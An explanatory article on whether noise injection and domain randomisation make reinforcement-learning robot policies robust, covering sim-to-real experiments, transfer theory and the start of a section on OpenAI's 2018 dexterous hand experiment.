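# Does training with noise make reinforcement-learning agents robust? The evidence from robot hands and domain randomisation

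## What does it mean to train an agent with noise or randomised conditions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents trained this way often fail when the conditions they meet in use differ from those in training. To prevent this, engineers may add random disturbances to what the agent senses or does, or train it in many versions of a simulated world, with random changes to properties such as weight, friction and lighting. They hope that an agent that has coped with this variety will also cope with the conditions it meets in use, often on a physical robot.

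Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up under a particular change of conditions. An agent may handle a heavier load but fail when the lighting changes, so calling it robust means little unless the change is specified.

### The learning problem and the reality gap

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm with seven joints to push a puck across a table to a target. This task illustrates most of the terms needed here. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, here 52 numbers for the positions and velocities of the joints, the gripper and the puck. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors measure of that state, possibly with errors or gaps. An *action* is a choice the agent makes, here seven target angles for the joints. The *reward* is the score for each step, here 0 when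 the puck is within 7 cm of its target and −1 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, here 100 steps or about four seconds, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights to increase the average return.

This takes many attempts. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million steps. A real arm making 25 decisions a second would need more than six weeks of nonstop pushing to collect that many, and it could damage itself or the table early in training. They used a *simulator* instead, a program that computes from approximate physics what would happen after each action. A cluster of 100 processor cores finished the training in about eight hours.

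A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets in use. Roboticists call it the *reality gap* when it arises because a simulator differs from the physical world. Peng and colleagues showed this gap by sending the same sequence of joint targets to a simulated robot arm and the real one. The shoulder, elbow and wrist followed clearly different paths in the two arms.

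*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists causes of the gap between simulation and reality, including links that bend, motors that lag and contacts that stick and slip. Batteries are a simple example. A motor's torque scales with voltage, which drops under load, but simulators rarely model the battery, so a policy may rely on a burst of speed that the real motors cannot deliver. Training can make the problem worse because it favours whatever scores well, and exploiting an error in the simulated physics may score very well.

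Aljalbout and colleagues also separate the reality gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. Nobody can build a perfect simulator, but a policy that did not depend on the simulator's errors would transfer anyway. Randomised training aims to reduce the performance gap without making the simulator more accurate.

### Where the noise enters and how long it lasts

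*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. With observation noise, the policy receives $\tilde{s} = s + \varepsilon$ instead of the true state $s$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error. With action noise, the policy chooses $a$ but the motors carry out some nearby $\tilde{a}$. Environment disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a delay or a heavier limb, change the effect of an action.

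For robots, it helps to divide variation in the environment further into three kinds. The first is variation in physical properties such as mass and friction. The second is temporary disturbances to how the environment responds, such as a shove or a delayed command. The third is variation in appearance, such as textures, lighting and camera angles, which changes the images the policy receives but not the physics.

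*Noise injection* is the usual name for adding random disturbances to observations, actions or the environment's response. *Domain randomisation* is training across many versions of a simulator whose properties are drawn at random. Most experiments mix the two, and Peng and colleagues did so with 95 randomised quantities:

| What varied | Range or size | Where it enters | When redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
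| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default | Physical properties | Each episode |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default | Physical properties | Each episode |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | Physical properties | Each episode |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 | Physical properties | Each episode |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 Ns/m | Physical properties | Each episode |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m | Physical properties | Each episode |
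| Strength of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default | Response to actions | Each episode |
| Time between actions | 40 ms plus a random extra averaging 1 to 8 ms | Response to actions | The extra at each step, its average each episode |
| Sensor error | Bell-shaped, 5% of each reading's own standard deviation | Observations | Each step |

The timing in the last column matters because it affects what a policy can learn during an episode. A puck's mass stays fixed for the whole episode, so the puck's early movements give information about it. Earlier readings don't help predict a sensor error that is redrawn 25 times a second, so the policy can only tolerate the error or average it out. The time between actions combines both patterns, since each delay is unpredictable but the typical delay is constant for the episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*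 (2021) formalises this distinction by defining each version of the environment by a "context" that can change between episodes but not within one.

In real use, conditions can change during a task, as when a robot picks up a load or loses a motor. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, therefore tests shifts set before an episode separately from changes that arise during it.

The simulated noise can be unrealistic. Many simulators draw sensor errors from a bell curve of fixed width, whereas real errors depend on motion, temperature and lighting, and persist from one moment to the next. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may overfit to this simpler noise and then fail with real sensors.

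Almost every training run also uses exploration noise, which has a different purpose. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out whether another action is better, so engineers add random errors to its actions. Peng and colleagues, for example, added an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians at every step. The learning algorithm treats the altered action as the one the agent took and learns what it leads to, and the noise can be removed after training. Action noise meant for robustness instead simulates an imprecise motor. It is added after the policy chooses an action, and the algorithm sees only the intended action, so the policy must learn to choose actions that turn out well despite the error. A report that an agent "trained with action noise" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind the engineers used.

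### What training maximises

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return in one environment:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\tau$ is the whole course of an episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. (Many versions also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that they count for less.)

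Domain randomisation wraps a second average around the first. Let $\mu$ be a list of simulator settings, such as the masses and frictions in the table, and let $\rho$ be the probability distribution that supplies them. Write $J(\pi,\mu)$ for the ordinary expected return, as defined above, when the simulator runs with the settings $\mu$. The new objective is then

$$J_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

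In practice, the computer draws an environment $\mu$, runs an episode in it, stores the result, updates the policy from stored episodes, and repeats. Worst-case methods replace the outer average with a minimum over a chosen set $U$ of environments, giving $\max_\pi \min_{\mu\in U} J(\pi,\mu)$ (*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Domain randomisation favours the policy with the highest average performance, even if that policy does badly in some conditions. An invented example is a pushing task in which half the tables are slippery and half are sticky. A policy that succeeds on 95% of slippery tables and 55% of sticky ones averages 75%, so domain randomisation favours it over a policy that succeeds on 70% of both. The second policy would work better in a factory with only sticky tables.

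The formula also has no term for environments to which $\rho$ gives no probability. If a policy does well in one of those, its success needs explaining, because training did not optimise for it. The obvious response is to widen $\rho$. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious. Engineers have no commonly used theory for deciding how wide $\rho$ should be. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, report that the choice of ranges remains largely empirical.

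### Origins

Training with noise is older than deep learning. In the 1990s researchers at the University of Sussex bred robot controllers by artificial evolution, which tests a population of controllers, recombines the better ones and repeats. Like reinforcement learning, this takes far more trials than are convenient on a real robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator should contain. They evolved controllers for the Khepera, a wheeled robot under 6 cm across, with no noise, with the level of noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that level. They then graded out of ten how closely each controller's behaviour on the real robot matched its behaviour in simulation. Controllers evolved with the measured level of noise matched best. They averaged 8.0 for avoiding obstacles, compared with 6.2 for no noise and 6.8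 for double noise, and 7.8 for seeking a light, compared with 5.6 and 5.4.

The experimenters assigned those grades subjectively, and each average covers five runs, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. One of the failures is more informative. A controller evolved under double noise had come to rely on that noise to reach the light in simulation. The noise occasionally pushed both of its faint light signals over a threshold at once, which drove it forwards. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and made very little headway.

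Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a controller can rely on steady noise like any other feature of a simulator, so the simulator should vary from trial to trial as well as within each trial. He divided a simulation's features into those that a controller needs and that have a counterpart in reality, and those the programmer added only to fill a gap. The first kind should vary a little, so that controllers tolerate inevitable modelling errors, and the second should vary so much that no reliable controller can use them.

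Jakobi demonstrated this with a crude simulation. A Khepera robot had to enter a T-shaped maze, notice which side a lamp shone from, and turn that way at the junction. Jakobi simulated the maze as two straight corridors with no junction between them. After travelling down the first, the virtual robot was placed in the middle of the second, rotated by ninety degrees. Corridor widths varied from 13 to 23 cm between trials. Along the stretch of wall where the simulation differed from a real junction, the sensor readings were sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. Controllers that succeeded consistently under these conditions worked robustly in a real maze. Jakobi also cautioned that no reliable controller evolves if there is too much variation, which still applies.

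Deep learning researchers revived the idea with randomised images. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions using only rendered hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture. The trained policy, which relied on a single camera, flew the drone through real corridors with some collisions and did better than the methods they compared it with.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple geometric objects precisely. The training images were rendered tabletops with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, random lights and random camera positions. On 480 webcam pictures of real objects, the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on average. The researchers explained that, given enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". However,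 the error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the network still handled real images less accurately than simulated ones. It also learned from labelled examples, received no reward and took no actions, so its success is evidence about vision but only limited evidence about how an agent would act.

Peng and colleagues extended randomisation to physics. Their best policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten of its real trials. The comparison is a little unfair because the successful policy also had a memory of earlier steps and the failing one did not. When neither policy had memory, the one trained with randomisation succeeded in 67% of trials and the other in none. That difference is still large, though each policy had a dozen trials or fewer.

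They also retrained the policy with one item held fixed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 64% without variation in link mass, 48% without variation in puck friction, 29% with a constant time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. By contrast, Tobin and colleagues had found that random noise on the images was the only one of six factors that made no difference to their detector. Which kind of noise matters evidently depends on the task. OpenAI's 2018 robot hand combined randomised physics with randomised images, and *Learning Dexterity* (Paino, Petron and colleagues, 2019) traces its ancestry through these three works.

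### Three degrees of shift

Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, and the policy succeeded 91% of the time. This result is more impressive the more the test differed from the training conditions.

A shift is *inside the range* when the changed properties take values that training covered, such as a puck mass of 0.3 kg when the simulator drew masses between 0.1 and 0.4 kg. It is *beyond the range* when a randomised property takes a value outside its interval, such as a puck mass of 0.6 kg. It is *of a new kind* when something changes that training never varied, such as the slope of the table, which was level in every episode.

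*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested agents on interpolation, to environments similar to those used in training, and on extrapolation, to environments different from them. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the same terms by the limits of the training values, and points out that a test can interpolate in one property while it extrapolates in another. Both terms assume that the training and test environments can be described by the same list of properties, each with a scale. A shift of a new kind changes a property that isn't on the list, so widening the existing ranges won't cover it.

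The degree of a shift depends on the training distribution as well as the test. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) keeps its test conditions fixed while it widens the training distribution, so tests that start outside that distribution end up inside it. Two studies that add the same weight to the same robot may therefore be testing different degrees of shift.

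Even within the range, some values can come up rarely in training. Peng and colleagues sampled friction on a logarithmic scale, so half of all training episodes had a value below about 0.7, although the range went up to 5.

The bag of crisps belongs partly to both categories. Its texture lowered the friction, quite possibly to a value covered in training, but its contents altered the contact in ways that none of the randomised quantities describes. The test shows that the policy tolerated one modest change that was partly new in kind, but not how large such a change could be before the policy failed.

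The same is largely true of *zero-shot transfer*, in which a policy goes from simulator to robot with no further training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of domain randomisation as bringing the real world within the range of simulated training environments. The robot's real mass and friction can fall within that range. Most simulators have no setting for worn gears, warm motors or a sagging battery, so these usually fall outside it. A policy that works on the robot without further training has therefore coped with at least some new kind of shift, though nobody has measured how large that shift is.

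## Why might randomised training make an agent robust?

Domain randomisation trains a policy only in simulated environments, so researchers have offered three explanations for why it can succeed on a real robot. Noise may smooth the policy, so that small errors in its observations barely change its actions. The range of simulated environments may include something like the real system. Or a policy with memory may infer from the early part of an episode which environment it is in, and act accordingly. One robot can benefit from smoothing, coverage and adaptation at once, but each would make a policy robust to different changes in conditions.

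A hypothetical gripper illustrates the differences. It holds an object of unknown weight $w$ by applying a force $a$, measured in the same units. It receives a penalty of $a$ for effort, and a further penalty of 20 if it drops the object, which happens when $w$ is greater than $a$. If engineers train the gripper only on objects of weight 1, it learns to apply a force of exactly 1, the smallest force that holds them. It would then drop an object of weight 1.01.

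### Smoothing

The mathematics of noisy inputs comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to the inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising the network for being sensitive to them. Take a network with one input $x$ and one output $y(x)$, and let $t$ be the correct answer. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error

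$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y(x)-t)^2\big]$$

Now add to each input a fresh random number $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. If $\xi$ is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the network's new output from its slope $y'$ and its curvature $y''$:

$$y(x+\xi)\approx y(x)+\xi\,y'(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2\,y''(x)$$

Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms containing a single $\xi$ vanish because $\xi$ averages zero, while $\xi^2$ averages $\eta^2$. The error with noise is then

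$$\tilde{E}\approx E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y'(x)^2+\big(y(x)-t\big)\,y''(x)\Big]$$

The curvature term drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the best network outputs the average correct answer for each input, so its errors $y(x)-t$ average zero at every $x$. Small noise moves the best network only by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. The curvature term already carries a factor of $\eta^2$, so it shrinks to the order of $\eta^4$, which is negligible. (The published formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term, which makes no difference to the result.) What remains is

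$$\tilde{E}\approx E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y'(x)^2\big]$$

With many inputs and outputs, the penalty adds up the squared slopes of every output with respect to every input. This is a type of Tikhonov regularisation. It steers training towards functions that change gently, and does so more strongly as the noise increases.

A policy smoothed in this way would change its actions only slightly when an observation changed slightly, whether because of a sensor error, a smudged lens or a property that nobody thought to randomise. Smoothing could therefore give some protection even against new kinds of shift.

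The protection covers only small disturbances, because the derivation drops all terms above $\xi^2$. This approximation is accurate only if the network's output is nearly linear over the width of the noise. The penalty also acts only on the slope at the training inputs and does not constrain the network's output far from them. If a robot picks up a load twice as heavy as any in training, its joints soon reach positions and speeds that small errors around the training examples would not produce.

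The result is also difficult to apply to reinforcement learning. Bishop derived it for two standard measures of supervised error, and the cancellation depends on averaging over correct answers. A reinforcement learner instead tries to maximise a return, and its actions affect what it observes next.

Suppose the gripper now has a scale that measures weight with a random error of standard deviation 0.1, and the weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If we train a straight-line rule to reproduce the correct force by minimising squared error, the noise reduces the rule's slope from 1 to about 0.89. The gripper then applies a force of about 1.45 to an object of weight 1.5, and drops it. Squared error treats too much force and too little as equally bad, but dropping an object is much worse than gripping it too hard. If the gripper instead learns from penalties that reflect this difference,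 using a rule that adds a fixed margin to the reading, the best margin is about 0.3, or three standard deviations of the error. The noise then leads the gripper to apply extra force as a precaution, while its force still rises one for one with the reading.

### Coverage

Coverage is the simplest explanation. If training included systems like the real one and the policy did well on all of them, it should do well on the real one too. Take the scale away again and train the gripper on weights drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. For any force $a$ in that interval, a fraction $1.5-a$ of the objects are too heavy, so the average cost is

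$$a+20\,(1.5-a)=30-19a$$

More force always lowers this, up to $a=1.5$, where the gripper holds every weight in its range and the cost is 1.5. But it then squeezes an object of weight 0.5 three times as hard as necessary, and it still drops an object of weight 1.6 every time.

Coverage therefore predicts that an agent will perform reliably but less efficiently inside the range, and will have no protection beyond it. It also predicts problems if the range is too wide. With weights from 0.5 to 25, the gripper minimises its penalty by applying no force at all, because the penalty is 20 for dropping everything and 25 for holding everything. This is one way too much variation can cause the failure that Jakobi warned of.

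A simulated pendulum shows the loss of efficiency in a trained agent. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) used one simulator as a substitute for reality, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and rod length of 1.5, and trained policies in a second simulator. Scores closer to zero were better. A policy trained on an initial guess of 1.0 for both values scored −771 on the hidden pendulum. Drawing both values evenly from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that contained the true values, gave −749, which was statistically no better. Estimating the values from 50 short measuring runs and training on that estimate alone gave −337, while ten runs gave −344.

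The estimates were still well off, with an average distance from the true values of 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Yet a policy trained on a single pendulum with these inaccurate values did far better than one trained on a range that included the true values. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a single policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular system. The gripper had the same problem with light objects. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm they used, normally produces a policy without memory, so the test provides evidence about coverage but probably not about adaptation.

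This case favours measurement because only two values were unknown and the training simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly, which no simulator can do for a real machine. Policies trained on the wide range may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps that every policy received. When Rizvi and Tomar made the hidden pendulum differ more from the initial guess and allowed no measurements, a wider range helped. Coverage seems most useful to engineers who know little about the real system and cannot measure it.

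As with the slippery and sticky tables, a good average can hide consistent failure in one environment. *SPiDR* (2025), which presents a method for safe transfer from simulators to robots, notes that meeting a safety limit across randomised simulators does not guarantee safety in the real environment. Suppose the gripper may drop no more than 5% of objects on average. A force of 1.45 meets that limit, but the gripper would drop every object in a warehouse that handles only objects of weight 1.48. *SPiDR* replaces the average with a pessimistic upper bound on safety violations in the real environment.

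### Adaptation

A policy with memory can avoid most of the wasted force. Suppose each episode consists of $H$ lifts of the same object, again with a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. On the first lift the gripper applies 1.5, which is always enough. How fast the object rises reveals its weight, and from then on the gripper applies exactly that much force. If the weight averages 1, the total force averages $1.5+(H-1)=H+0.5$. A gripper without memory applies a total of $1.5H$, and one given the weight in advance would average $H$. Over 100 lifts, the totals are 100.5 with memory, 150 without and 100 with advance knowledge.

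No engineer needs to program this adaptation. Training rewards the highest average return, and a policy that uses early evidence to identify its environment scores higher than one that doesn't. Randomisation is what makes adaptation useful, because a gripper trained only on weight 1 would gain nothing from sensing how fast the object rises. OpenAI later looked for this adaptation in its robot hand by measuring how performance changed during an episode.

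We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether the gripper will lift an object with a weight of 1.6. When the first lift fails, the gripper has evidence that the object is heavier than any in training. One learned rule might raise the force until the object moves, and so succeed on the second attempt. Another might match the force to the weight but never exceed 1.5, since no training object needed more. Both rules earn the same score in training, so which one a network learns depends on its design and on chance. The outcome is also uncertain for new kinds of shift. For example, the agent's response to low friction might work on a slope if the two are similar enough.

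| | Smoothing | Coverage | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | Helps if the disturbance is small | Helps, but wastes effort on easy cases | Helps after a short period of learning |
| Beyond the range | Helps if the disturbance is small | No reason to expect help | Depends on how the learned rule extends |
| New kind of shift | Helps if the disturbance is small | No reason to expect help | Depends on resemblance to a familiar change |
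| Memory | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |

Peng and colleagues' results with the pushing arm fit a mixture of these explanations. Randomisation helped even the policy without memory, which adaptation cannot explain. Adding memory helped further, which neither smoothing nor coverage would lead us to expect, though this gain is small enough to be partly luck.

### A theory of transfer with memory

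*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) formalises the argument about memory as theorems. It builds on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *latent* Markov decision process is a collection of $M$ such tasks. At the start of each episode, one of them is picked at random, and the agent has to act in it for $H$ steps without being told which one it is. Domain randomisation creates this situation, with one task for each version of the simulator.

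In a single known task, the current state is all an agent needs to act as well as possible. In a latent one, earlier steps carry information about the hidden choice, so the best policy generally uses memory. Chen and colleagues ask how much the policy from domain randomisation, $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$, loses on the real system compared with a policy designed for that system. Write $\mu^*$ for the real system's settings and $J^*(\mu^*)$ for the best return any policy can achieve there. The loss after transfer is

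$$\mathrm{Gap}=J^*(\mu^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\mu^*)$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the gap cannot exceed $H$. If the gap grows in proportion to $H$, the policy keeps losing reward at the same average rate for as long as it runs, but if the gap grows more slowly, the average loss per step approaches zero.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The real system must be one of the $M$ simulators. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, though possibly enormous, and the agent must observe the true state. Training must find the policy with the best possible average performance over the simulators. Finally, the agent must always be able to recover, meaning that it can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is called the diameter.

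The strongest result needs the simulators to be distinguishable. For any two of them, there must be some action in some state whose possible outcomes have probabilities that differ by at least $\delta$ in total. With $S$ states, the gap is then at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^3\,\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where $O$ leaves out a constant factor. The length of the task appears only inside logarithms, so a long task costs hardly more than a short one. The gripper has the same pattern, since its extra cost of 0.5 didn't depend on the number of lifts. Without the condition on $\delta$, the bound becomes

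$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

which grows roughly with the square root of $H$. The loss per step still shrinks towards zero.

Chen and colleagues begin their proof by constructing a policy that explores. It seeks out the states and actions that best distinguish the simulators, rules out simulators that don't match what happens, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. Suppose this exploring policy loses at most $C$ in return compared with the best policy for whichever simulator is real. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the highest average return over the $M$ simulators, so that policy's average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss on the real system is at most $MC$.

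If the simulators are too alike to tell apart, the exploring policy may never identify the real one, but it doesn't need to, because almost the same actions work well in all of them. For this case, Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps learning while it acts and loses only about $\sqrt{H}$ over the episode.

They also prove that some of the conditions are necessary. For a suitably difficult collection of simulators, every policy, even one with memory, loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H$, as it did for the gripper that squeezed every object with a force of 1.5. Without recovery, it can also grow in proportion to $H$, because a mistake made before the agent knows which environment it is in may be permanent.

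Most real ranges are continuous, so the number of possible simulators is infinite and the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. For this case the theory asks how often a random draw comes close. Let $p_\varepsilon$ be the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real system, and let $L$ limit how fast the policy's return changes with that distance. The gap is then at most

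$$O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H\mathcal{N})}}{p_\varepsilon}+L\varepsilon\right)$$

where $d$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complex the collection of simulators is. The first part grows without limit as $p_\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

### Too many candidate simulators

The bounds are very loose when there are many simulators, although Chen and colleagues describe their conditions as mild. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens the logarithms in the bound for distinguishable simulators, but the bound still grows as $M^3\log(MH)$, so doubling the number of candidate simulators, $M$, makes it about eight times larger. The bound for indistinguishable simulators grows more slowly, roughly as $M^{3/2}$.

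A rough calculation shows how little this guarantees. With 100 simulators, a diameter of 10 steps, and the unstated constant in the square-root bound set to 1, the bound is smaller than $H$, and therefore informative, only for episodes longer than about 2.6 billion steps, which is more than three years at 25 decisions a second. Peng and colleagues' episodes lasted four seconds. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, it is consistent with their success but can't explain it.

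Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that, when properties are randomised over continuous ranges, the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real one shrinks exponentially as properties are added. Suppose that "close" means within a tenth of the range's width on either side of the true value. A draw is then close in one property with probability 0.2, in two with probability 0.04 and in ten with probability of about one in ten million. Peng and colleagues randomised 95 quantities and trained for about a million episodes. Even with only ten such properties, they would probably never have drawn a close match.

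Their policy still worked, so a close match in every property can't be necessary. Many properties may hardly affect the task, and the analyst can leave those out when choosing how the bound measures distance. If only three of the 95 quantities mattered, about one draw in 125 would be close. A single behaviour may also suit a large part of the range, just as a force of 1.5 holds every object up to that weight. The argument about high dimensions is therefore a better reason to doubt the guarantee than to doubt the method.

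Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the objective. Their policy minimises its largest loss over all the simulators, with each loss measured against the best policy for that simulator. If the exploring policy loses at most $C$ everywhere, so does this worst-case policy, including on the real system. The bound therefore no longer contains $M$ or $p_\varepsilon$. They prove that the gap grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, even with noisy, partial observations. However, the proof requires the system to obey linear equations with Gaussian noise, which rules out an object that suddenly slips or hits a table.

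Fickinger and colleagues keep the average but change the distribution. They analyse *offline domain randomisation*, which fits the distribution of simulators to recordings from the real system before policy training begins. A recording consists of $N$ transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. The method searches for the bell-shaped distribution of settings, with centre $m$ and spread $\Sigma$, that makes the recorded transitions most probable:

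$$\max_{m,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\mathcal{N}(m,\Sigma)}\Big[P_\mu(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\Big]$$

Here $P_\mu(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that a simulator with settings $\mu$ moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the recordings accumulate, the centre converges to the real system's settings and the spread shrinks to zero. With enough data, more than half of all draws fall within any chosen distance of the real system.

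This removes the factor of $M$ that came from averaging, because the real system's share of the average rises from $1/M$ under uniform sampling to at least one half under the fitted distribution. The bound falls from $M^3$ to $M^2$ for distinguishable simulators, and from $M^{3/2}$ to $M^{1/2}$ for the others. In the calculation with 100 simulators, the time falls from three years to under two hours, which is still much longer than a typical robot episode.

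A spread of zero means no randomisation. The theorem therefore implies that, in the limit, it is best to identify the real system and train on it, which agrees with the pendulum experiment. Randomisation is useful before then, while there is too little data to determine the settings. Fickinger and colleagues warn that the fitted spread can collapse while the centre is still wrong, so they add a bonus for keeping it wide. This is one of several practical ways to fit ranges to real data.

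The guarantee assumes that the recorded transitions are independent, although successive readings from a moving robot are closely related. It also requires that no other distribution of settings could produce the same behaviour, but a log of a robot lifting only light boxes may fit several motor strengths equally well. For such partial data, Fickinger and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the fit converges to the set of distributions that explain the recorded situations. The real settings are only one member of that set.

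### Which assumptions a real robot breaks

According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), which trains a controller to balance a pole on a cart, all known bounds on the gap under domain randomisation assume, at a minimum, that the set of actions is finite. Real motors violate this assumption because they accept a continuous range of commands. This is probably the least harmful violation, since rounding motor commands to fine steps seldom changes what a robot can do.

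Recovery is a more serious problem, because a hand that drops an object usually can't pick it up again, and a walking robot that falls may break. These robots are in the most danger during the exploration that the proof relies on. The first lift in the gripper example was safe only because a force of 1.5 was certain to hold everything in the range.

The bounds also assume that training finds the policy that performs best on average over all simulators, which training neural networks by trial and error does not guarantee. Robots rarely observe their full state, and their settings can drift during an episode, so an early inference about those settings can go out of date.

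The requirement that returns change gradually from one simulator to the next can also fail. Fickinger and colleagues argue that a small change in mass or friction usually changes the probabilities of what happens next only slightly, even where contacts make the motion abrupt. This is probably true of many tasks, but not of the gripper, where a force of 1.5 holds up an object of weight 1.50 but not one of weight 1.51.

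The most important assumption is that the real system is somewhere among the simulators. This is false for every real robot, because of the reality gap. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the policy's gap on the real system is at most its gap in the fitted mixture of simulators plus $4H^2\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real system's probabilities for the next state and the mixture's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

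This bound gives little reassurance because its extra term grows with the square of $H$. In an episode of 100 steps, the gap can't exceed 100 in any case, and the extra term reaches 100 when $\Delta$ is only 0.0025. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in a single situation is therefore enough to make the bound uninformative. A policy may still tolerate far larger errors, but the evidence for that has to come from trials on physical robots.

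## What did OpenAI's 2018 robot-hand experiment show?

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained policies in simulation to turn a block in the palm of a robot hand, then ran them all on the same real hand with no further training. They trained one policy with the full set of randomisations they had devised, and others with some or all of these removed. This was an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what they contribute.

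### The task

The Shadow Dexterous Hand is a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Twenty motors in its base move the joints by pulling on tendons. Each trial begins with the block on the palm, and the hand has to turn it to a target orientation. When the block comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the computer sets a new one. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends more than 80 seconds on one target, or reaches 50 targets.

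The score is the number of *consecutive successes*, meaning targets reached before the trial ends. The median was 13, and a trial allowed at most 50. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) misreported this as the hand succeeding "just 13 out of 50 times".

Every 80 milliseconds the policy receives the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. It then chooses one of 11 settings for each of the 20 motors. Its reward at each step is the reduction in the angle between the block and the target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. The network has a memory and did better on the real hand than versions without one.

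A motion-capture system of 16 cameras tracked light-emitting markers on the fingertips. In most tests, it also tracked the block. In others, a separate neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras.

Andrychowicz and colleagues did not use the touch sensors in the fingertips because the readings depend on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, which would have been hard to simulate. Leaving the sensors out removed one difference between the simulation and the real hand that the policy would otherwise have had to learn to tolerate.

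### What varied in the simulator

The simulator, MuJoCo, treats the hand and block as rigid bodies and applies forces directly to the joints. The real hand has rubber fingertips that deform and tendons that stretch. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not try to model these properties accurately. They varied the properties that the simulator did have, and added rough imitations of some that it lacked:

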